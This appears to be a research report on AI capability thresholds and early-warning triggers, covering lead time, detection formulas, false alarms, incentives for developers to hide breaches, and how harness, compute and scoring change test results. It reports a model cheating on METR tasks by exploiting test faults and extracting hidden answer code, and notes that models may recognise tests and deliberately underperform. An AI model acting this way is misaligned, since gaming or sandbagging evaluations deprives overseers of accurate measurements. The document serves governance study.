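The doubling times describe a smooth curve, but a developer that tests only finished models sees capability rise in steps. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026 and, after correcting a statistical mistake in March, just under 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of about 2.2, or up to 2.8 if the correction would have lowered the older figure by the full 20% that METR reports for recent models. A release would need to improve the horizon fourfold to cross the whole buffer from just below the trigger.

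Even a 2.2-fold jump between models would leave too little warning. If one model scored just under two hours, its successor would score about four and a half hours, less than one doubling below the limit. At one doubling every 89 days, the limit would be about two and a half months away, and another jump of the same size would take the next release past it. METR added Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to its chart only two months apart.

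The size of this jump is uncertain. In a March analysis of its statistical methods, METR (2026) found that when it counted only tasks it had kept private, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would put the model still below the eight-hour limit. A few public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well account for almost all of the difference, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

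Larger jumps are possible, but there is little evidence of them so far. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen reasonable arguments that much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The larger runs happened, but he found no very large jumps, and GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. Anthropic's Mythos is a later candidate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a sudden step, but that Anthropic's internal models suggest a more general acceleration. METR's older tasks can't settle the matter, because METR considers any horizon above 16 hours on them unreliable.

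A developer that tests unreleased versions of its models can see its progress in smaller steps than the public does. Outside testers may see larger steps than the public. METR, for example, takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases for lack of capacity.

Google's framework addresses faster progress only by saying that the company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind only 10% for how it sets the frequency of its tests, partly because it doesn't specify the buffer. The paper objects to making the frequency depend on noticing a jump in capabilities, because by then the jump may be too large to prepare for. This seems right, and it also applies to moving the alert threshold, since either adjustment protects only against later jumps.

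### The chance that tests miss a crossing

The lead-time condition assumes that the first test after a breach detects it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) provides a formula for how likely tests are to miss a breach. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity and assigns each test to the level it can detect. A model always fails the tests above its true level, y. Below y, the tests' sensitivity, r(u), is how readily they reveal danger of severity u. The developer's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects.

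Suppose the threshold is at y\* and the model has passed it. Only tests for levels between y\* and y can reveal this, because the model fails the harder tests and the easier ones show nothing about y\*. Divide this stretch into thin slices of width du. The tests in a slice detect the danger with probability r(u)du, and the developer misses the crossing only if every slice fails. The product of all those chances of failure is

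probability of a miss = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y\* to y.

With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, a model one step above the threshold goes undetected 61% of the time, and a model two steps above it 37% of the time. With a sensitivity of 2, the chances fall to 14% and 2%.

Bova and colleagues simulate a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one point per time step. They chose these numbers only for illustration. In the first scenario, detection comes 0.5 steps late on average. In the second, where tests are a quarter as sensitive, it comes 1.5 steps late, and just under 10% of crossings are still undetected by the end of the scale. Setting sensitivity to 2 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second reproduces these results.

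The results are much worse if testing is sparser above the threshold. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 from level 6 upwards, the developer with the weaker tests has a 40% chance of never detecting the crossing, compared with about 10% for the developer with the stronger tests. The average delay with the weaker tests falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average includes only detected crossings. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly it had caught past breaches could therefore wrongly conclude that they were improving. If the threshold lies above the level where sensitivity drops, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% in both scenarios.

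METR similarly had few long tasks. Its January 2026 set had 228 tasks, of which only 31 were meant to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Adding long tasks lowered the upper end of METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, their report on METR's November evaluations, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

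### Applying the formula to two levels

The paper's simulations have one threshold, but we can use the same formula to calculate how well a lower trigger would work. The following figures are our extension and do not appear in the paper. If the trigger is at 3, the limit is at 5 and sensitivity is constant at 0.5, the chance that the trigger has fired by the time a model reaches the limit is 1 − exp(−0.5 × 2), or 63%. With a sensitivity of 2, it is 98%.

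However, a trigger that fires just before the limit is of little use. If the developer needs one time step to build safeguards, and danger still rises by one per step, the trigger has to fire before the model reaches level 4. The chance of that is 39% with the weaker tests and 86% with the stronger ones. If a miss counts as no warning, the developer gets an average of 0.7 steps of warning with the weaker tests and 1.5 with the stronger ones, out of a possible two.

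A developer could try to make up for weak tests by widening the buffer. In this formula, the chance of a warning by the limit depends on the sensitivity multiplied by the width, so tests with a quarter of the sensitivity need a buffer four times as wide to be equally likely to fire. To reach 98% with a sensitivity of 0.5, the trigger would have to be eight steps below the limit, but the scale has only five steps below it. Even a trigger at zero would have fired by the limit only 92% of the time, so the developer could get a dependable warning only by improving the tests.

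Better tests don't help if one release crosses the entire buffer. At a sensitivity of 2, a model that goes from 2.9 to 5.1 will almost certainly set off the trigger, but it will already be past the limit. To get any lead time, the developer would need to test the model partway through training or have a wider buffer.

Testing more often may also help less than it seems. Bova and colleagues assume that an unchanged test gives the same result each time for dangers the model could already pose. A developer that repeats its old tests every month would therefore learn only about dangers the model has newly become able to pose. The developer would need new tests to detect a danger it had missed. The assumption is probably too strict, since results do vary between runs in practice, but repeating a test doesn't correct flaws in its design.

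The single scale is a bigger simplification. It suits designs such as Google's alert thresholds better than designs whose two levels concern different abilities. Bova and colleagues point out that the greatest risks may come from combinations of abilities, such as planning over long periods and colluding with other AI systems. A model could become much more dangerous by gaining one missing skill, even if no earlier test had shown a high level of danger.

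Danger could also rise slowly at first as general ability grows, and then very quickly. A developer that had measured only the slow part would overestimate how long the buffer would last. Nobody knows how to estimate r(u) for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues conclude that they can't readily translate the results of evaluations by METR and Apollo Research into sensitivities. Real sensitivities also depend on how reliable the test scores are and whether the developer is trying to find the danger. The 63% and 98% figures are therefore useful for comparing designs, but they don't estimate how well any existing trigger works.

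### False alarms

Bova and colleagues also assume that tests never detect a danger that isn't there, though they accept that real tests can. This matters when the estimate is the highest level that any test detects, because one false positive is then enough to set off the trigger. If a developer runs ten independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Adding tests to catch more real breaches would raise that chance further.

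False alarms waste money on safeguards and may delay useful models. They also give developers a reason to doubt real alarms. Bova and colleagues warn that a developer working to a tight deadline may dismiss the first signs of danger as false positives, then put its remaining effort into justifying that decision. It may design new tests to support the decision, and their results then distort later estimates. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on clear thresholds while designing the tests, so that they don't debate them once results come in. This would make a real alarm harder to dismiss, but the developer would still need an agreed way to recognise a false one.

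Experience with other kinds of warning suggests that more sensitive alarms are not always better timed. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tests whether AI models can warn of dangers in streaming video. On 481 videos that contained a risk, the models that warned most readily missed fewer dangers. But most of the extra alarms came too early to count as valid warnings, and the paper attributes many of the well-timed ones to chance.

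For this reason, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which studies alarms for failures in a language model's responses, compares each alarm with a random one that goes off equally often. The same comparison would be useful for capability triggers. If a trigger has a 40% chance of a false alarm in each round of tests, and there are four rounds before a model reaches the limit, the trigger has an 87% chance of firing in time by luck. A developer whose trigger always fired before the limit might therefore learn very little about whether its tests worked.

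Developers can waste less work on false alarms by starting with a mild response. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes natural hazard warnings that rise in level as the hazard gets closer, even if its expected severity and certainty stay the same. An AI developer could similarly respond to a first alarm by running new tests, and start building expensive safeguards only when the remaining time approached the time needed to build them. This works if there is time to spare. In the task-length example, the developer has about one month at the fastest pace but needs four, so it would have to start building at the first alarm and accept that some of the work might be unnecessary.

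Reporting takes less effort than applying safeguards, so a reporting threshold can allow more false alarms. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends setting reporting thresholds very conservatively while the project develops better-defined ones. A government would then receive reports on many harmless models, but it would be less likely to learn of a dangerous one too late.

### Where to put the tests

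Bova and colleagues advise developers against concentrating their tests just above the threshold they care about, although the formula for a miss might suggest doing so. If the threshold is still far away, a developer that tests this way won't see danger rising towards it and may wrongly conclude that there is no hurry. It might then spend less on tests or have no safeguards under way when the alarm comes. Harm might also occur below the threshold if the developer has set it too high.

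Testing only around the level that current models seem to have reached causes a different problem, because tests tend to underestimate danger. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the average shortfall settles at about two steps, the whole width of the buffer between 3 and 5. If the developer uses that low estimate to aim its next tests, it will aim too low again, and the error will grow. The developer will also be slow to notice if danger starts to rise faster.

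Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing each period's fixed testing budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. The first group shows how fast models are approaching the threshold, and the second limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed. So in a two-level scheme, some tests should cover the range between the trigger and the limit, where they can set off the trigger and show how much of the buffer is left.

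Starting early is also easier. A developer that delays has to build the same tests in less time, and knows less about how fast danger is rising and therefore where to aim them. Competition makes delay more likely. Bova and colleagues simulated a developer that spends less on new tests as the rewards for releasing better models grow. Its existing tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, giving the developer good reason to trust them, but then sensitivity collapses, leaving very little chance of detecting the crossing.

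## Models and interviews on when developers would hide a breach

A developer may miss a breach because its tests are weak or its budget is small, but it may also prefer not to find one. It has little reason to hide a breach of a lower trigger with mild consequences, but such a trigger also changes little. When crossing a trigger can stop training, as under the Venice proposal, the developer benefits from appearing to stay below it.

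### The cost of reporting

A simple model helps to show when hiding a breach pays. Suppose a developer knows or strongly suspects that its AI system has passed a threshold. Reporting the breach costs it C in safeguards, delay and lost sales. If it hides the breach, there is a chance q that someone catches it, and it then pays a penalty P. It also gives up B, the value to the developer of the preparation it would have done after reporting. The developer hides the breach if

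C > qP + B.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar condition for data-protection law, in which a firm complies only if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by what the firm would lose if caught. The extra term B allows for the possibility that a developer wants some of the safeguards anyway.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper by legal scholars, predicts that some developers will try to keep their models from being classified as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

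Gaming through the choice of tests, effort, timing, definitions or thresholds probably has a lower q than lying about a recorded result. A lie leaves the true result somewhere in the company's files, whereas a half-hearted test produces only a low score that the company can plausibly excuse. Auditors may not help much, since audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The paper recommends either stating openly that an audit doesn't cover some kinds of deception, or combining unusually deep access and demanding tests with strong disincentives for misrepresentation.

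### One threshold compared with two

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose there is a single threshold, P is 200 and B is 10. Reporting a breach costs the developer 100 and hiding it costs 200q + 10, so the developer reports only if q is at least 0.45.

The cost of 100 can also be split into 20 at a lower trigger and 80 at an upper limit. Before any report, the chance of catching a hidden breach, q, is 0.1. If the developer reports a breach of the trigger, outside testers arrive and raise q at the upper limit to 0.4.

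A short-sighted developer considers one level at a time. At the trigger, reporting costs 20 and hiding costs 200 × 0.1 + 10, or 30, so it reports. At the limit, reporting costs 80 and hiding now costs 200 × 0.4 + 10, or 90, so it reports again. A q of 0.1 was enough to produce the first report, although it would have been far too low to produce one under the single threshold.

A far-sighted developer takes into account what the outside testers will do to its position at the limit. It has four options:

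| Choice | Cost at the trigger | Cost at the limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report both breaches | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Report the trigger, hide the limit | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Hide the trigger, report the limit | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Hide both breaches | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The developer hides both. In general, hiding both costs 400q + 20, so the developer reports only once q reaches 0.2. Using two levels lowers the detection probability needed for reporting from 0.45 to 0.2, but below 0.2 the developer still hides both and the regulator gets no warning.

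Outside testing deters this developer from reporting the trigger. Without it, the developer would report the trigger at a cost of 20 and hide the limit at a cost of 30. The regulator would get an honest warning but wouldn't learn when the strict safeguards were due. With outside testing, reporting the trigger also raises the developer's cost at the limit from 30 to 80, so an honest report costs 70 in total, compared with an apparent cost of 20 under the rule. If testing followed a fixed schedule regardless of what the developer reported, this extra cost would disappear and a q of 0.05 at the trigger would be enough to make the developer report it.

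### What the result depends on

The far-sighted developer assumes its models will reach the limit. If it instead gives this a probability s, reporting costs 20 + 80s and hiding costs 30 + 30s, so at a q of 0.1 it reports the trigger if s is 0.2 or less. A developer that gives little weight to distant costs behaves the same way. Developers therefore have less reason to be honest as the limit seems closer and the warning becomes more urgent. A wide buffer may improve honesty as well as lead time.

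In the example, the developer also faces the full penalty of 200 for hiding a breach at either level. If the law instead divided the 200 between the levels in proportion to their costs, hiding both breaches would cost only 40 at a q of 0.1, and the far-sighted developer would not report until q reached nearly 0.4. That would remove most of the advantage of having two levels. In this model, a small fine for concealing an early warning defeats the purpose of having the warning, though a regulator might think such a fine appropriate.

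A less important simplification is that the table treats the two levels as separate gambles. A developer caught at the trigger would presumably get the outside testers anyway and then report the limit, which would raise the cost of hiding from 60 to 65 and lower the q needed to about 0.18.

A penalty of twice the cost of the safeguards is probably too high an assumption for company policies. In 2024, Bova and colleagues noted that these were voluntary commitments with no explicit consequences for breaking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published or announced frameworks and described many of the measures in them as voluntary. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that legislation such as the AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly requires such frameworks. That should raise P. If P were 50, even a developer certain of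 being caught would do better to hide a breach of the single threshold, at a cost of 60 rather than 100.

Raising the penalty may not be enough, because q can change in response. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses the paradox of penalties, a result from games between an inspector and someone who might break a rule. Checking is costly, so in equilibrium the inspector checks only often enough to remove the gain from cheating. A heavier penalty lets it check less often but doesn't reduce cheating, because the frequency of cheating depends only on the inspector's own payoffs. In the example, doubling P to 400 would be just enough to make the far-sighted developer report at a q of 0.1. If the inspector then halved its checks, hiding would again cost 60. Later work has debated whether the paradox survives in repeated games or with more players, both of which seem likely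 in AI regulation.

Repeated checks can raise q. In the data-protection example, an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those it inspects, so it has a 32% chance of finding any particular fault. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to about 69%. One audit would be enough to make the far-sighted developer report with two levels but not with one. Three would be enough in either case, but AI models may pass through the whole buffer well before the third. The 69% figure also holds only if each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault, and a developer that knows which tests an auditor repeats every year can prepare for them.

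### Goodhart's law and bunching below a line

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A test score is a useful sign of danger as long as nobody cares what it is. Once a score of 65 triggers a burdensome duty, a 64 may mean that the model is weaker, or that the developer stopped trying to get a higher score. Developers usually want high scores, and train and market their models accordingly, so the worry with most benchmarks is inflated scores. On tests of dangerous capabilities, thresholds like this one give developers a reason to want low scores instead.

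*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audit criteria could turn into box-ticking for this reason, and recommends combining standard evidence requirements with professional judgement. Adding judgement would make it harder to satisfy a rule with a carefully arranged score, but it would also leave room for the after-the-fact arguments that Koessler and colleagues warn about.

*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) gives a more exact account of behaviour near a cut-off. It studies tax notches, which are jumps in tax that occur when crossing an income line raises the rate on a person's whole income. Suppose the rate is 10% for incomes up to 100,000 and 15% on everything for anyone who earns more. A person who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000, and would have to earn about 105,900 to keep the same amount under the higher rate. Any income in between leaves them with less. People who would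 otherwise have earned an amount in that range, or somewhat above it, therefore have a reason to stop at 100,000. This produces a pile-up just below the line, called bunching, and a gap above it. If the higher rate applied only to income above 100,000, the incentive to stop there would be much weaker and there would be no gap.

A capability threshold works like a notch, because solving one more problem can trigger a whole set of duties. Using two levels replaces one large notch with two smaller ones, and safeguards that rose gradually with capability would come closer to removing the notch. Slemrod (2013) finds in *Buenas notches* that notches are worse for welfare than smooth schedules unless they are cheaper to administer or easier for people to notice. Both exceptions seem relevant to AI, because a company can't easily install part of a security programme and a regulator needs to know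 on which day a duty began.

Slemrod also describes a response that doesn't involve misreporting. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon came on the market. A rule can't cover every attribute of a product, so producers shift towards the ones it leaves out. The AI equivalent would be a model that scores below the threshold on the named tests but is still useful for dangerous work those tests don't cover.

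The lower trigger brings scrutiny more than direct expense, and some evidence suggests that scrutiny alone can cause bunching. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that Spanish firms cluster just below €6 million in reported revenue, the level at which the tax authority starts to monitor them more closely.

Many people don't respond to a notch. Of the wage earners in Pakistan whose incomes fell in the range where nobody gains by being, about 90% stayed there, which Kleven and Waseem attribute to frictions such as inattention and the difficulty of changing one's income. An AI company with a policy team is unlikely to overlook a threshold that it wrote itself. But it has less control over its position than a taxpayer filling in a form, because it can't train a model to an exact level of skill and would lose customers by holding back general ability, so it could more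 easily adjust the measurement.

Staying just below a line can also be what the rule was meant to achieve. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings, and the rest was a change in what they reported. A developer that kept a model under the trigger by leaving hazardous biology out of its training data would have made the model safer. An outsider who saw only the score couldn't distinguish this developer from one that had tested carelessly. It would also be hard to look for a pile-up across the industry with much confidence, because only a handful of companies release frontier models, whereas Kleven and Waseem had the records of every personal income tax filer in Pakistan over several years.

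### Researchers' views on red lines

Interviews with AI researchers provide separate evidence of how they regard such limits. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews concerned AI that automates AI research, the subject of one of the IDAIS red lines. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if a system crosses it. That definition is broad enough to include a lower trigger, if it demands a big response.

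The sample wasn't random, and none of the core questions was about whether a company would hide a breach. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the problems specialists foresee than of how common any view is.

Participants were divided on whether red lines were a good idea. Self-interest can't fully explain the doubts, because former company researchers and nonprofit staff had them too, as well as people whose employers the rules would bind. The clearest division by affiliation was over automated AI research. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Someone who doubts that the danger will arrive may see less need for a limit on it, but Field and colleagues don't establish that this explains the disagreement on red lines.

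Even supporters saw difficulties, including what the paper calls the specification problem, in which making a threshold more precise weakens its connection to the risk it stands for. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with whether AI is about to improve itself out of control. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the real worry, but one participant pointed out that even routine compiler optimisation, which makes software run faster, might count.

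In terms of the model, precise wording raises q because outsiders can prove that a developer broke the rule, but it also lets the developer know exactly what score to stay under. Vague wording removes that exact target but lowers q, since the developer can defend its own reading of the rule. The specification problem would exist even if every developer were honest, and gaming makes it worse.

Other participants doubted that anyone could enforce red lines. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Most of the relevant activity may also be hidden from outsiders. Of the 20 participants with a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models publicly. The most common reason was that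 a release would help competitors. Keeping models internal would lower q, because outside users could not discover a capability that the company had missed or concealed. Participants also mentioned pressures toward disclosure, including staff who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. A company that promotes its automated researchers to investors will find it awkward to deny having them to a regulator.

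Participants also disagreed about timing. A former company researcher worried that early red lines would handicap beneficial work and late ones would be useless. A researcher at a frontier company expected that any threshold fixed now would look "pretty silly" later. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds, often without being asked about it directly. Their proposals included mandatory reports on how far AI research has been automated and more visibility into internal use.

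Developers should report more honestly when reports have no fixed consequences, because C is small. But a developer that expects a government to act on its reports will take that future action into account, just as the far-sighted developer takes into account the cost of outside testing. Transparency therefore avoids creating an incentive to hide a breach only while the information is little used.

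### Preparation and multiple indicators

One reply is that reporting benefits the developer. A developer that starts building safeguards at the trigger is less likely to face an expensive halt at the limit or to cause a disaster that ruins the company. In the example, B would have to rise from 10 to 30 at each level for the far-sighted developer to report when q is 0.1. That rise is plausible if the safeguards take a long time to build and customers value them.

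However, a developer can often prepare in private. It could improve the security of its model weights without telling anyone why, and keep most of B while hiding the breach. If B is zero, the far-sighted developer needs a q of 0.25, and a developer facing the single threshold needs 0.5. Only the benefits that depend on disclosure, such as expert help from a government or credit with a regulator, should count in full. Competition may shrink B further. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a company's own safety measures work less well if its rivals don't adopt comparable ones.

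*Certified Safe* (2024), which sketches a system of government approval for frontier models, is more optimistic. It argues that even profitable drug companies have strong reasons to behave well, because they need a regulator to keep approving new medicines. Frontier AI companies would be in the same position because newer models overtake theirs every year, so the paper concludes that they would attempt evasion only in extraordinary circumstances. In the model, losing future approvals would add to P, perhaps by a lot. This deterrent works only where developers need approval for each model. A company that faced a halt at the upper limit while a rival pulled ahead might also consider its circumstances extraordinary.

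The other reply is that several indicators are harder to game than one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends overlapping tests that check one another, because a hidden assumption in a single test's design may cause a capable model to fail it. The paper recommends this for reliability, but the overlap should also make deliberate underperformance harder to hide. If each of five independent indicators has a 5% chance of exposing a hidden breach, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, which is above the 0.2 needed to deter the far-sighted developer.

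The indicators have to actually be independent. Five tests that the same team runs with the same lack of effort will all give low scores. A better combination would be test results, the company's own use of the model, and reports from outside users, because a developer would have to manage each one differently.

The rule for combining the indicators also matters. If a breach counts only when all of them agree, a developer needs to suppress just one, and extra indicators make gaming easier. If any one is enough, the developer has to keep all of them down, but false alarms become more frequent. A mild response to any single indicator, such as a closer look by outside testers, would keep the burden of false alarms low, but a far-sighted developer would still count that scrutiny among the drawbacks of triggering an indicator.

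## Experiments on how reliably tests measure capability

A two-level rule needs a test result that shows which side of a threshold a model is on. The result depends on the software that testers put around the model, the computing power they allow, what they count as a success and how often they repeat the test. Honest testers can get these choices wrong, and a developer that wants to stay below the trigger can choose settings that lower the result. In experiments published in 2026, one such choice changed the result enough to move a model across a threshold set in the middle of the range.

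### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The games don't test anything dangerous, but they show how much a model's score can depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its task and manages its memory of earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, published on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A warning threshold set at 80% would have been crossed only with the Provider Adapter harness.

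The better run cost about $19,000 and the worse one about $26,000, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the difference. The amount of reasoning testers requested also affected scores, but mainly with the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting, 38.6% at medium and 54.8% at high, so whether it crossed even a 50% trigger would have depended on the setting. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, about twice its score at the low setting. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

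ARC Prize has good reason to report both scores, because the Standard harness lets testers compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. For a threshold on dangerous capability, the higher score is usually the better guide, because an attacker will use whatever works best. But testers need to keep the harness the same when they measure progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain was 55 points with the same harness. A developer that used the mixed figures to forecast when its next model would reach an upper limit would predict a date that was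 far too early.

### Scores that rise after release

Testers can also find a better harness after a model is in use. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The model scored 13.3% on the public set with the official harness. When OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much text, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model would have crossed a 25% threshold only in the second test.

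OpenAI had an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support its finding. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, already used both settings, so the official test had understated what customers could do with the model. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims an even larger gain for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. Because the company is describing its own product, the claim would need an independent check before anyone based a safety buffer on it.

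*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound on capability for this reason, and recommends that developers disclose how they tried to bring out the capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, similarly argues that a capability claim without these details is only a claim about one test configuration.

### How much computing the test allows

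The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much hacking ability testers miss when they stop a model early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, the most capable models had a horizon of about two hours. With a limit of 50 million, it was about 14 hours. These models would therefore cross an eight-hour threshold with the higher limit but not with the lower one.

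AISI attributes the gap to the number of tokens a model needs, which rises roughly in proportion to the time a task would take a skilled person. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that would show a model nearing an upper limit. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that tested with a small budget would underestimate both how capable its models were and how fast they were approaching the limit.

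Extra computing helps much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although the comparison used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, a far larger budget increase added only 0.3 points.

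The size of this elicitation gap depends on where the comparison starts. On TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, published evaluations typically allow between about 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from the top of that range to 10 million tokens added only 1.3 points. AISI's summary of its research on larger budgets reports a rise of about 25% on software engineering benchmarks, starting from 1 million tokens. A developer could cite the first figure to argue that its tests already found nearly everything, and a critic could cite the second to dispute that.

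McFadyen and colleagues found that further attempts helped on all five benchmarks where they studied them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, further attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. Whether a fair test should include this feedback probably depends on the threat. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, whereas an amateur following laboratory advice may not find out for days. Testers can also miss a capability because some models may recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

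### What counts as a success

GPT-5.6 Sol showed METR how much a result can depend on scoring. In some of METR's software tasks, the model exploited faults in the test or used methods that the instructions ruled out. In one, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same kind of harness. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, then depended on how it treated those attempts:

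| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Position against a 24-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate of the model's capability put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest would have put it far beyond any model METR had measured. Discarding the attempts in which the model was suspected of cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed.

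METR's standard rule makes sense for measuring useful software work, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't done the job. It is less suitable for a threshold on hacking, where accessing hidden files could itself be a dangerous skill. Counting the attempts as successes would also have been wrong, because it would have credited the model with long tasks it never did. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based mainly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That judgment may well be right, but it depended partly on evidence from the company under evaluation.

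The choice of tasks can have a similar effect. The larger set of tasks that lifted METR's estimate for o3 past two hours also raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from about two and a quarter hours to about three and a half. GPT-5 would have passed a three-hour threshold only on the second estimate, and the March correction of up to 20% might then have put it back below. In a METR (2026) post on the limitations of the time-horizon research, one of its main authors warns that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

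### How many attempts testers make

Chance affects a test's result even when the harness, budget and scoring rule are fixed. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. If the attempts are independent, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the model's true success rate is about 11% to 60%.

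If a trigger fired when a model succeeded in at least 40% of attempts, Mythos Preview's observed rate would fall below it, but its true rate could easily be above it. A model that succeeds half the time would still get three or fewer successes in about 17% of batches of ten. If its developer ran two batches and reported only the worse one, the chance of a result that low would rise to about 31%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range of plausible true rates would narrow to about 22% to 40%. Running that many attempts would take a lot of compute, because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each one.

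The result also depends on the scoring rule. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%), so it would breach a 40% trigger based on partial progress. It would also breach a trigger that required only one complete attack. The best rule depends on whether an attacker could use a partial attack or make many attempts.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model, which AISI tested a month later, finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This apparent doubling could be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of around 45%, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before. In earlier work on token budgets, AISI acknowledged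 that its samples were large enough to show the effect of extra computing but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

More attempts at the same task wouldn't show how the model would do on other networks. AISI also notes that its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real attack could be harder, so the test may make a model look more dangerous than it is.

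### A laboratory trial with beginners

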